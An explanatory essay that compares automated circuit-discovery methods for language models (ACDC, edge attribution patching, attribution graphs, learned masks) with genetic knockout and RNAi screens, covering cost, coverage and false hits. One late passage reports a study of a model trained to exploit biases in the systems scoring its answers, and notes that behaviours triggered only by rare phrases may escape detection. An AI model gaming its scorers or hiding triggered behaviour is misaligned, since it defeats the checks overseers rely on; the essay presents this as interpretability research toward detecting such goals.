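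ACDC is the method closest to a knockout screen, because it disables parts and records what happens. But each strain in the yeast collection lacks one gene and is otherwise intact, whereas ACDC's procedure is more like deleting thousands of genes from a single strain in succession and deciding after each deletion whether to restore the gene. Whether ACDC keeps an edge therefore depends on what it has already removed. If two edges carry the same information, it can drop the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues test edges from later layers before those from earlier ones, and edges from higher-numbered heads before those from lower-numbered ones. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, yet the order affected the result in one of their experiments.

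Patching each edge separately in an otherwise intact network would match the yeast design better. Syed and colleagues did this on a small model but found that it required too much computation for GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues did it for six tasks the following year. They caution that a circuit assembled from separate scores may be less accurate than one from ACDC. This may be because testing edges separately doesn't show whether the chosen edges work together.

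### Predicting the screen from gradients

Edge attribution patching avoids nearly all of these runs. It uses gradients, which measure how fast a readout changes as an activation changes. Training a network requires gradients, so standard software can compute them for every activation in one backward pass, which runs from the output back to the input. Neel Nanda had already used gradients to approximate activation patching, and Syed and colleagues applied the idea to all edges at once.

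The method runs the network on the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, then does one backward pass on the clean one. For an edge from u to v, the score is

score(u → v) = (z′<sub>u</sub> − z<sub>u</sub>)<sup>T</sup> · ∂L/∂(input to v)

where L is the readout and the superscript T, with the dot, means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up. The first factor is how much u's output would change if someone patched it. The second is how sensitive the readout is to a change at v's input. If u's output would fall by 2 and the readout rises by 0.3 for each unit that v receives, the predicted effect is −0.6.

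EAP needs less computation than ACDC because edges share these factors. All edges out of u have the same difference in activation, and all edges into the same input have the same gradient, so in GPT-2 small, 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges. EAP needs three passes for each pair of prompts, while ACDC may need more than 30,000.

Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over many pairs of prompts, ignore the sign and keep the k highest-scoring edges. No value of k is clearly correct. Hanna and colleagues try sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and more if necessary, looking for a circuit with 1–2% of the edges that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. They also found that building a circuit step by step from the scores gives better results than taking the highest-scoring edges. To compare tasks, they rescale a circuit's performance m as (m −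 b′)/(b − b′), where b is the full network's performance on the clean prompts and b′ its performance on the corrupted ones. Biologists similarly express each result in a screen relative to the positive and negative controls.

EAP predicts the results of a knockout screen. It is as if the yeast geneticists had turned each gene down very slightly, measured the change in growth, and scaled it up to estimate the effect of deleting the gene. The prediction is accurate if the readout changes linearly between the clean and corrupted values, but in a neural network it often doesn't.

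Syed and colleagues checked EAP's predictions against real patching on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The two sets of scores agreed weakly, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, from which they concluded that EAP overstates effects about twofold. That conclusion is doubtful because an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and two equally spread sets of scores with that correlation would give a slope of 0.52 without any general overstatement.

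The evidence is better for a few extreme edges. As one edge's activation moved gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the readout rose quickly and then levelled off, so a prediction from the initial slope was too high. Even so, EAP recovered hand-built circuits about as well as ACDC, perhaps because a ranking can be useful even when the individual scores are imprecise.

### When the gradient is flat

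A gradient can also miss an effect entirely, a problem researchers call saturation. Suppose the readout is min(a, 1), which rises with an activation a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. On the clean prompt a is 3, so the readout is 1. Patching a to its corrupted value of 0 lowers the readout to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 and ranks it last, although removing it would destroy the whole behaviour.

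The fly geneticists relied on the same kind of curve, since a fly can usually do without one of its two copies of a gene. A biologist who tested each gene by removing only one copy would conclude that hardly any genes matter.

Averaging the gradient over the path from the corrupted to the clean value solves the problem in this example. The gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 3, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the change in activation gives (1/3)(−3) = −1, the correct value.

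Hanna and colleagues built this idea into EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input affect a network's output. They blend the two prompts in m steps and average the gradients:

score(u → v) = (z′<sub>u</sub> − z<sub>u</sub>)<sup>T</sup> · (1/m) Σ<sub>k=1…m</sub> ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂(input to v)

Here x and x′ are the numerical encodings of the clean and corrupted prompts. A blend of the two doesn't correspond to any actual sentence, but the network can still process it. In theory the method takes m times as much computation as EAP. The researchers found that m = 5 was enough in practice.

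A handful of steps gives only a rough average. With five steps, the formula samples the example at a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first point lies on the slope, so the score is −0.6 instead of −1. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines the sum with the points shifted one step towards the corrupted prompt, which would give −1.2. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoint of each step, which would also give −1.2. The error of this midpoint rule shrinks with the square of the number of steps, but only for smooth curves, and min(a, 1) has a sharp corner.

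The example also simplifies EAP-IG by changing only the activation *a*. The real method changes the input, which in turn changes activations throughout the network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that this requires only one set of blends, while blending the activations directly requires a separate set for each layer. Hanna and colleagues found that this slower version performed about as well as their own.

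Moving everything together lets EAP-IG detect parts whose effect has saturated, but it can also make EAP-IG underrate parts that only work in combination. Suppose the readout is the product ab, and a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a alone takes the readout from 1 to 0, an effect of −1, which plain EAP predicts correctly. In EAP-IG, b shrinks along with a, so the average gradient for a is only 1/2 and its score is −1/2.

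It also works with the KL divergence, which plain EAP does not. On the clean prompt, the network's divergence from itself is zero. This is the minimum, because the divergence can never be negative, so every gradient there is also zero. The blended prompts produce different predictions and so provide usable gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts this as an advantage because researchers typically also use KL divergence to test a circuit's faithfulness. However, a search that optimises the measure used to judge it will tend to score well whether or not it has found the right parts.

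### Building a more readable substitute

ACDC and EAP usually treat an attention head or a whole MLP layer as a single part. Such large parts have many unrelated functions, and even a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore broke the computation into features before looking for connections.

A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output. Its encoder turns the input x into feature activations a = f(W<sub>enc</sub>x), where W<sub>enc</sub> is a matrix of learned weights and f sets all values below a threshold to zero. Its decoder turns the active features back into an output, ŷ = W<sub>dec</sub>a. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real layer's output y and penalises the use of many features at once, so only a small fraction of the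 features are active on any token.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the reconstructed output of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup> = Σ<sub>ℓ′≤ℓ</sub> W<sub>dec</sub><sup>ℓ′→ℓ</sup> a<sup>ℓ′</sup>

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLT-Forge* that cross-layer transcoders reduce duplication. With a separate transcoder for each layer, nearly the same feature tends to appear in several layers, which clutters the graph.

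The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with transcoder features, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

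A substitute model that disagrees with the original half the time would be a poor guide, so the researchers adjust it separately for every prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns (which determine how much each position reads from the others) and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original network. They then add error nodes to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but because the adjustments guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

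### Drawing an attribution graph

With attention fixed, features influence one another along straight lines, and the only remaining bend is each feature's own threshold. An edge from feature s to feature t gets the weight

A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> w<sub>s→t</sub>

where a<sub>s</sub> is the source's activation and w<sub>s→t</sub> is a linear weight. This weight combines what s writes, how the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns carry it forward, and how strongly t responds to it. A source with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. Adding up all the edges into t gives its total input before the threshold, so the graph accounts completely for why t was active in the adjusted model.

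The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the error nodes. Nothing leads into an error node, so a path traced back to one ends there. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, report that error nodes are often so common that they block the important paths.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rank nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and keep those responsible for about 80% of it. They then keep the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, but a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the cut-offs as arbitrary, chosen by hand to make the graphs readable without losing important paths.

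In one case, the researchers gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right position. "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it affects the output mainly by directing attention, which the graph leaves out because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

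The same problem would arise with the IOI circuit, because its S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the name movers' attention. An attribution graph could show that "Mary" reached the output but not why the name movers attended to "Mary", which is the more interesting half of the mechanism. The joint review mentions a recent extension that accounts for attention, but *CLT-Forge* still holds attention fixed.

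Researchers use most of the computing resources to train the transcoder, before they make the first graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for a model with 9 billion. Draye and colleagues trained a transcoder for a model with about 1 billion parameters in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor hours. They also had to store the model's activations on 300 million tokens, which took about 4 terabytes even after compression. Once the transcoder is trained, researchers can make a graph for any prompt with roughly one backward pass per active feature. ACDC and EAP need no such training, but researchers have to write new pairs of prompts for each behaviour.

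### From a profile to an experiment

An attribution graph is closer to an omics profile of one sample than to a screen, because researchers record which features are active on one prompt without disabling anything. In their review, Lindsey and colleagues liken the graphs to "execution traces", since they can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. The graph is more informative than an RNA profile, though. It includes a calculated influence for every connection, and pruning removes active features that have little influence on the output.

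Researchers still need to test the calculation, since activity was a poor guide to importance in yeast. The review also treats attribution graphs as sources of hypotheses that they should check by intervening.

Ameisen and colleagues did so in the original network, usually by reversing the sign of a group of features and measuring what changed downstream. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the words about sport and another from the name, which meet at "basketball". Suppressing the start of one path lowered the score of "basketball" without doing much to the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel. But they kept the attention patterns fixed during these tests as well, so they could not detect any effect that works through attention.

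In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for a model that processes both images and text. They ran all their interventions with transcoders in place of the MLP layers, so their results show that the circuits work in the modified model, but the original may work differently.

| Method | How it scores a connection | Cost | Closest biological experiment |
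|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes the edge and reruns the network | Up to one forward pass per edge for each prompt | Knockout screen, except that deletions accumulate |
| EAP | Multiplies the change in activation by a gradient | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts | Computed prediction of a knockout screen |
| EAP-IG | Does the same with an average of m gradients | In theory m times EAP; m = 5 is common | Computed prediction that allows for saturation |
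| Attribution graph | Multiplies a feature's activation by a linear weight | Transcoder training, then about one backward pass per active feature | Omics profile of one sample, with calculated influences |

### Masks and hybrids

Researchers have since developed many more algorithms, most of them variations on EAP. The toolkit that Seth and colleagues released in 2026 includes 13, ten of which belong to the EAP family. One of these, EAP-GP, replaces EAP-IG's straight path between the prompts with a path that adapts to the network, which takes about twice as much computation.

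An alternative is to learn a mask, which gives every edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the numbers together so that the network keeps its behaviour with as few edges as possible. UGS, a method included in *MIB*, stores a parameter p for each edge and converts it into 1/(1 + e<sup>−p</sup>), the estimated probability that the edge belongs to the circuit. None of the classic screens works like this. Because the numbers are trained together, a mask can take account of how edges work together, whereas the yeast screen tested genes singly and ACDC tests edges one after another.

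Learned masks need a long training run. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for several methods on the IOI task with GPT-2 small. EAP took 4 seconds on one H100, and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask, took 2,921 seconds. The paper's hybrid method ran EAP first with a lenient threshold, then trained a mask starting from the surviving edges, which cut the time to 1,579 seconds. The lenient threshold mattered because S-inhibition heads get low individual scores, and a strict EAP search discarded some of them. Syed and colleagues had earlier recommended a similar combination of EAP followed by ACDC. Biologists do much the same when they screen the genome with a cheap readout and then study the candidates more closely.

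A further possibility is to train a policy, a model that learns from earlier searches which edge to test next.

### Easier than a cell, with complications

In all these methods, unlike in biological screens, making the same cut on the same prompt gives the same result every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Replogle and colleagues needed many cells per perturbation, and many control cells, to separate real effects from chance. A circuit search needs many prompts too, but only because the behaviour may vary between prompts.

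Interventions on a network are also complete and precise. A researcher can patch any edge, however similar it is to its neighbours, and the patch replaces exactly the chosen value. In contrast, the yeast screen missed some near-duplicate genes, and the Perturb-seq screen barely repressed some of its targets.

EAP uses the network's known wiring more than any other method, because its backward pass requires the exact function that links every part to the output. Biologists have no such function for a cell, so they could not even roughly predict the results of a genome-wide knockout screen from three measurements.

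Unlike a gene deletion, most of the algorithms require each clean prompt to be paired with a well-matched corrupted one. Seth and colleagues call writing these pairs the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely confined to a few standard tasks. Only two of their 13 algorithms can work without such pairs. One learns a mask from clean prompts alone, and the other splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows the relevant part through the network.

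The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what a search can find. For the IOI task, Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John", to a name such as "Sally". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so every activation before that word is identical in the two prompts. In this circuit, the previous token heads act just after the first "John". Patching therefore replaces their output with an identical copy, and EAP multiplies the gradient by an activation difference of zero. Neither method can detect the heads' contribution with these prompts, however important it is. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing all the names.

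Attribution graphs need no corrupted prompt, but they describe a substitute model, which may be misleading about arithmetic. According to the joint review, there is evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task instead contain features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. The review suggests that transcoders can break up such geometric structures because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

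## What automated searches cover and what they leave out

The yeast deletion collection included nearly every gene, but its creators grew it under only a handful of conditions and measured only growth. A search of a neural network can also be almost complete in one respect and very narrow in others, so it helps to separate three kinds of coverage. Coverage of components is the share of the network's parts that a search tests. Coverage of inputs is the range of prompts on which it tests them. Coverage of behaviours is the share of the network's behaviours that anyone has searched.

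ACDC and EAP cover a model's components very well. Either can test every edge in GPT-2 small, except where the choice of corrupted prompt hides an edge's effect. But they cover only one behaviour at a time, using prompts and a metric that a person has supplied.

Automated circuit searches often use only a few, similar prompts. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used 20 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for each behaviour, so a search through some 32,000 edges can depend on 20 variations of much the same sentence. No search could cover inputs as completely as it covers components. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to run.

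The choice of metric further narrows what a search covers. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated which subgraph of a given size best approximates a model's full output. In a variety of models, a small subgraph made up mostly of early-layer nodes could reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the most probable next tokens). A search that scores only those tokens could therefore discard most of the network, even if the discarded parts affect less likely tokens. KL divergence only partly fixes this, because it weights each token by the probability that the full network gives it.

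### One search policy for many behaviours

ACDC and EAP start from scratch for every new behaviour. Khadka instead trained a single policy to search for circuits in GPT-2 small, then tried it on behaviours that were absent from its training. Before each search, EAP-IG ranks the edges and passes on the top 3,000. The policy removes up to 30 of these at a time, or all the remaining edges out of one component, until it decides to stop. Training rewards it for increasing

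Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, f is the circuit's faithfulness, τ is a target for f, and w and λ are weights. Faithfulness here is 1 if the circuit's predictions match the full network's, and 0 if they are no closer than with every edge cut. The first term grows as the circuit shrinks. The second is a penalty that applies only when f falls below the target. Since λ is much larger than w, the policy learns to cut as much as it can while staying above the target.

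The twelve training behaviours were four versions each of three tasks: IOI, completing a range of years and completing the documentation of Python functions. Khadka tested the policy on seven other behaviours. Without further training, it found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.997 for choosing a pronoun to match a name, but only 0.83 for a simple syllogism. After a short round of extra training on each behaviour, all seven circuits reached at least 0.89. For the behaviours with known circuits, the policy's circuits contained most or all of the components earlier researchers had identified. This overlap is a fairly weak test, because the graph has only 158 nodes and a circuit with several hundred edges could connect to most of them.

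ACDC found smaller circuits than the policy for nine of the ten behaviours on which Khadka compared them. For IOI, ACDC kept 211 edges and the policy kept 1,123. The policy used about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took about 600,000. It would therefore have to search roughly 100 new behaviours before it used fewer passes overall than ACDC. With the extra training, which takes about 40,000 passes for each new behaviour, it would always use more. Khadka does not claim an overall saving and presents the result as evidence that a search procedure can carry over from one behaviour to another.

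That evidence is useful, but the policy does little to widen the range of behaviours studied. A person still has to supply prompts and a metric for each behaviour, and six of the seven test behaviours already had published circuits. Khadka also left out induction, one of the best-studied behaviours, because its circuit in GPT-2 small is so diffuse that a faithful version required about 16,000 candidate edges, far too many for the policy to search. On another behaviour, naming a country's capital, ACDC did not exceed a faithfulness of 0.72 at any threshold Khadka tried. If researchers mostly study behaviours that their methods can handle, compact circuits will seem more typical than they are.

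### Behaviours chosen by clustering

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) also automated the choice of behaviours. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, they used an algorithm to sort ordinary text by what happened inside Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters.

They took passages from The Pile, a large public collection of text, together with the token that came next in each. They kept only passages where the model's loss on that next token was at most 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the experiment, meaning it gave the correct token a probability of at least about 90% or 74%. They also dropped passages whose last token had appeared earlier followed by the same next token, because these are easy to predict by induction and would otherwise have been common.

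For each remaining passage, the researchers built a long vector from the model's internal state, then grouped passages with similar vectors. Some vectors recorded activations, and others recorded each component's estimated effect on the prediction. The researchers also used the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, a technique adapted from earlier work by Eric Michaud and colleagues. Passages with similar gradients probably rely on similar parts of the network. The researchers clustered 100,000 passages by their gradients and 8,192 by each of the other kinds of vector.

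They then searched for a circuit for each cluster. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct an activation from itself instead of computing a layer's output from its input. A cluster of assorted passages has no natural corrupted prompts, so the researchers estimated what would happen if they set each feature to zero:

effect of feature a = m(x with a = 0) − m(x), where m = −log P(correct next token)

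They summed each feature's effects over all positions in a passage, averaged the totals over the cluster and kept the features above a threshold. For one circuit they set the threshold at 0.4, meaning that removing a feature with that effect would cut the probability of the right token by about a third. The procedure needs no hand-written prompts, but it uses zero as the replacement value, which Conmy and colleagues had argued against.

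The pipeline produced thousands of clusters, each with its own circuit. Marks and colleagues call evaluating them an open problem, and the circuits in their online collection have no labels. They did test circuits for a few grammatical tasks they had chosen themselves. For one of these, they raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to annotate by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it reproduced only about a fifth of the model's performance. Without a similar test, nobody would know whether an automatically found circuit was just as incomplete.

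Two clusters also proved less uniform than they looked. Cluster 382 contains sequences that the model has to continue, such as a list of chapters in which the next number is 4. Its circuit includes general features that can advance many numbers and letters, as well as several narrow induction features that recognise patterns like "A3 … A" and copy information from the 3. The filter had removed exact repeats, but the answer in these passages is a new number, so induction can still contribute.

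In cluster 475, the next word is "to". One mechanism responds to words that can come directly before an infinitive, as in "They were excited to". Another responds to an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". Both mechanisms influence the output in the last layer without fully merging.

The researchers designed the clustering to group passages that rely on similar mechanisms, but these mixtures make it risky to count each cluster as one mechanism. The circuit search also averages over a cluster, which hides which passages use which mechanism. Researchers could disable one mechanism and check on which passages the model no longer gives the right answer, a test comparable to the fly geneticists' crosses between similar mutants.

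### A thousand Wikipedia prompts

Marks and colleagues kept only confident, correct predictions, which excluded the model's mistakes and close decisions. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, filtered their prompts nearly the opposite way. They collected 1,000 Wikipedia snippets of one or two sentences and tried to avoid those where the next token was almost certain or was a common function word.

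The researchers made an attribution graph for each snippet with Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and used a language model to group and label the features. A second language model then rated how interesting each graph was by criteria the researchers had written. They used the ratings to choose ten graphs to read themselves, and found two interesting.

One of the two graphs came from the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Many of the active features related to rivers, although the prompt had not mentioned water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so the researchers suggest that the features reflect planning. The features may instead reflect only an association, because "North Fork" is usually part of a river's name. The other graph came from a sentence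 that breaks off after "Academy Award for Best". It contained separate groups of features for several award categories, which suggests that the model was promoting several plausible endings at once.

The rate of two out of ten can't be applied to the other 990 graphs, because a model picked the ten for being interesting. To estimate how many good graphs the ratings missed, someone would have to read a random sample of the rejected ones. Whether a graph is interesting is also much vaguer than whether a fly's egg hatches.

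Patel and colleagues also kept fewer components in each graph so that they could process so many inputs. They kept only the nodes responsible for about 40% of the influence on the output, half the share that Ameisen and colleagues kept, which left roughly 40 to 80 nodes per graph. This pruning could remove a mechanism that works through many weak features before the rating model or a person examined the graph.

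### Insight for a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that reading their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku by hand gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. The case studies they published are all successes.

These case studies show that certain mechanisms exist, but they are poor evidence of how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues call the cases a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. The graphs do not explain how attention patterns form, so a behaviour that depends mainly on where heads attend is more likely to end up among the failures. Someone who knew only the published cases would therefore underestimate how much of the model's work happens in attention. The researchers also chose the prompts, so success on a quarter of them does not mean that they understand a quarter of what the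 model does. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The failures are difficult to interpret too. In about half of the rhyming poems they investigated, Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible rhyme words at the end of the previous line, before the model had started the line that would use them. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned a word for which the transcoder had no feature. The graph would have the same gap in either case. Similarly, the researchers say that if a safety audit using their methods found nothing worrying in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

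No attempt so far is broad in every respect:

| Search | Who or what picks the behaviours | Inputs | Components examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC or EAP | A person | Prompts written for one behaviour | All edges |
| Khadka | A person | 20 pairs of prompts for each of 19 behaviours | 3,000 of about 32,000 edges |
| Marks and colleagues | A clustering algorithm | Up to 100,000 passages with confident, correct predictions | All autoencoder features |
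| Patel and colleagues | A language model's ratings | 1,000 filtered Wikipedia snippets | About 40 to 80 nodes per graph |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Researchers, from graphs they could interpret | Prompts chosen by hand | Features that survive pruning |

### Gaps that more prompts would not close

Some omissions come from the tools themselves. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained fail to reproduce about 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and the share of variance missed is a poor guide to how much the omission matters. In the third MLP layer, the autoencoder missed only 1% of the variance, but replacing the layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction lost 12% of what the layer contributes to predicting the next token. In the fifth attention layer, the autoencoder missed 17% of the variance, but the same replacement lost only 5% of the layer's contribution.

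Marks and colleagues keep the reconstruction errors of their sparse autoencoders in the circuit as separate nodes, and attribution graphs also include error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so researchers cannot dismiss them as noise.

Frozen attention patterns are a limitation of attribution graphs in particular, and researchers have begun to address it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add these explanations to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which identifies the signals that make a head attend from one token to another. It needs one forward pass and no substitute model, though the circuits it returns are specific to a prompt. ACDC and EAP can already detect effects on attention, because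 they treat each head's queries and keys as separate inputs.

Behaviours that no test prompt elicits are a harder problem. If a model acts differently only after a rare phrase, and no prompt in the search includes that phrase, the parts responsible may appear inactive every time. A better transcoder would not help if the relevant features never became active.

Some hidden behaviours do leave traces on ordinary prompts. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the systems that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Features related to these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the model, even when the biases were irrelevant. This is encouraging for finding hidden goals with a limited set of prompts, but the researchers already knew about the biases, which made the features much easier to recognise.

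### What "this part does nothing" can mean

In yeast, whether deleting a gene has a visible effect depends heavily on the conditions tested. In a rich medium, deleting a gene has no obvious effect for about 80% of yeast genes. In 2008, geneticists ran 1,144 assays that exposed the deletion strains to a wide range of chemicals and environmental stresses, and found that 97% of the deletions affected growth. They concluded that nearly every gene is necessary for optimal growth under at least one condition.

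Precise measurements can reveal some effects without unusual conditions. *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* describes an early part of the collection, covering deletions of 2,026 genes. Only 17% of these genes were essential in rich medium. But when the researchers measured the growth of more than 500 strains in parallel, 40% of the strains had a defect in either rich or minimal medium.

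*Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) combined 14,495 published screens of yeast deletion strains. Almost every gene had a strong effect in at least one screen, but the median gene had a strong effect in only 0.6% of screens. A biologist who picked a few screens at random would therefore see no strong effect from most genes, and might conclude that those genes do nothing.

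It is hard to tell from these numbers whether every gene matters somewhere. Turco and colleagues counted an effect as strong if a strain was more than three standard deviations from the most typical one. If the measurements followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% would be that extreme by chance, so a gene with no function would probably pass the test at least once in a thousand screens. The median rate of 0.6% is about twice that, but real measurements often include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. The 97% figure should be read with similar caution, because more assays also create more opportunities for a chance result.

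The choice of screens is also biased. More than half of the screens Turco and colleagues collected measure growth, and 96% of the environments tested for growth involve a chemical compound. Genes for making the amino acid tryptophan showed strong effects in 12.5% of screens, one of the highest rates of any pathway. The researchers think that many chemicals interfere with yeast's uptake or use of tryptophan, so more than a thousand apparent roles may reflect a single role. They also found more hits than expected among genes for transport within the cell and for controlling transcription, perhaps because biologists had designed more screens around those processes. Circuit researchers also repeatedly study the same few tasks, so a head that contributes to IOI has had many more chances to appear important than one that contributes to an unstudied task.

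In the autoencoder for Pythia-70M's third attention layer, only 12% of the features became active at least once on a batch of 512 tokens. During training, Marks and colleagues reset a feature only if it had stayed inactive for 12,500 steps, or about 200 million tokens. Many features that seem dead on a page of text may respond to rarer inputs, just as many yeast genes seem unnecessary until the medium changes.

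In either field, a part that appears to do nothing may be idle under the conditions tested, may have an effect below the threshold, or may affect something the readout does not measure. Another part may also have taken over its function. No screen can show that a part is truly dispensable, because researchers would have to rule out all of these possibilities for every condition.

Researchers can sometimes prove from a network's weights, without running the model, that a component has no effect, a kind of proof that biology lacks. For example, a neuron whose output weights are all zero cannot affect the output on any prompt. Few cases are likely to be that simple, so researchers can usually show only that replacing one activation with a particular value leaves a particular score unchanged on a particular prompt.

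## False hits and results that do not repeat

A component that has no effect in one search may matter in another. A search can also return an edge that contributes nothing to the behaviour, which biologists call a false positive, or false hit. Raising the threshold reduces false hits but misses more of the real parts.

Even a low error rate can produce many false hits when most parts are irrelevant. Suppose that 262 of 32,000 edges belong to a circuit. A threshold that catches all 262 and admits 1% of the rest returns about 580 edges, more than half of them false. A stricter threshold that catches half of the real edges and admits 0.1% of the rest returns about 160, of which 80% are real. A laboratory that can retest every hit may prefer the longer list, while someone who wants to read the circuit straight away will prefer the shorter one.

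Conmy and colleagues saw this trade-off on the IOI task. With a threshold of 0.0575 and a fairly coarse graph, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the hand-built circuit, but missed the negative name mover heads. With a threshold of about 0.004 and a finer graph, ACDC kept 443 edges. The result included the negative name movers, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

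The threshold does not cap the total error, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the whole circuit. Makou and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.0006 on the language model Pythia-1.4B. The finished circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's by 0.50, nearly 800 times the threshold.

### Three screens for the same virus

Three RNA interference screens from 2008 showed how badly hit lists can disagree. Brass and colleagues, König and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues each searched most of the human genome for genes that HIV needs, and each reported a few hundred at most. Any two of the lists shared only a few per cent of their genes, and just three genes appeared on all three. The pairs still overlapped more than they would by chance, since two random lists of 280 genes out of 20,000 would share about four.

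False hits were one likely reason that results did not repeat. RNA interference uses a short piece of RNA, about 21 letters long, that is meant to match only its target gene's messages. But a match of about seven letters near one end can be enough to partly silence another gene, which biologists call an off-target effect. There are 4<sup>7</sup>, or 16,384, possible seven-letter sequences, so a stretch of 1,000 letters has roughly a 6% chance of containing any particular one. Across 20,000 genes, that gives more than 1,000 accidental matches, although most have little effect.

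Missed genes also reduce the overlap, even if every hit is real. Suppose HIV needs 600 human genes and each screen detects a random 30% of them. Each list then has 180 correct genes, but any two lists share only about 54. The teams also ran different experiments. König and colleagues used a modified virus wearing another virus's coat protein, so their screen could not find the genes that HIV needs to enter a cell using its own coat. The lists overlapped more in pathways and protein complexes than in individual genes.

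Two circuit searches can disagree and both be right if they missed different parts of the circuit or were designed to answer different questions. Researchers therefore need an independent standard to find out how many of the hits are false.

### Marking ACDC against earlier work

Conmy and colleagues used hand-built circuits as the answer key and translated each one into a set of edges. There were 1,041 edges for IOI, 262 for Greater-Than (finishing a range of years) and 37 for Docstring (completing the documentation of a Python function). They ran ACDC at many thresholds and, for each run, calculated the true positive rate (the share of the key's edges that ACDC found) and the false positive rate (the share of all other edges that it kept).

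Plotting one rate against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a method that ranks every edge in the key above every edge outside it, and about 0.5 for a random ranking. The researchers drew the curve pessimistically between the thresholds they tried, which alone can bring a score below 0.5.

ACDC's scores depended heavily on how they ran it:

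| Task | KL divergence, corrupted values | Task's own metric, corrupted values | KL divergence, zeros | Task's own metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Compiled model, proportions | – | 0.68 | – | 1.00 |
| Compiled model, reversing a list | – | 0.20 | – | 1.00 |

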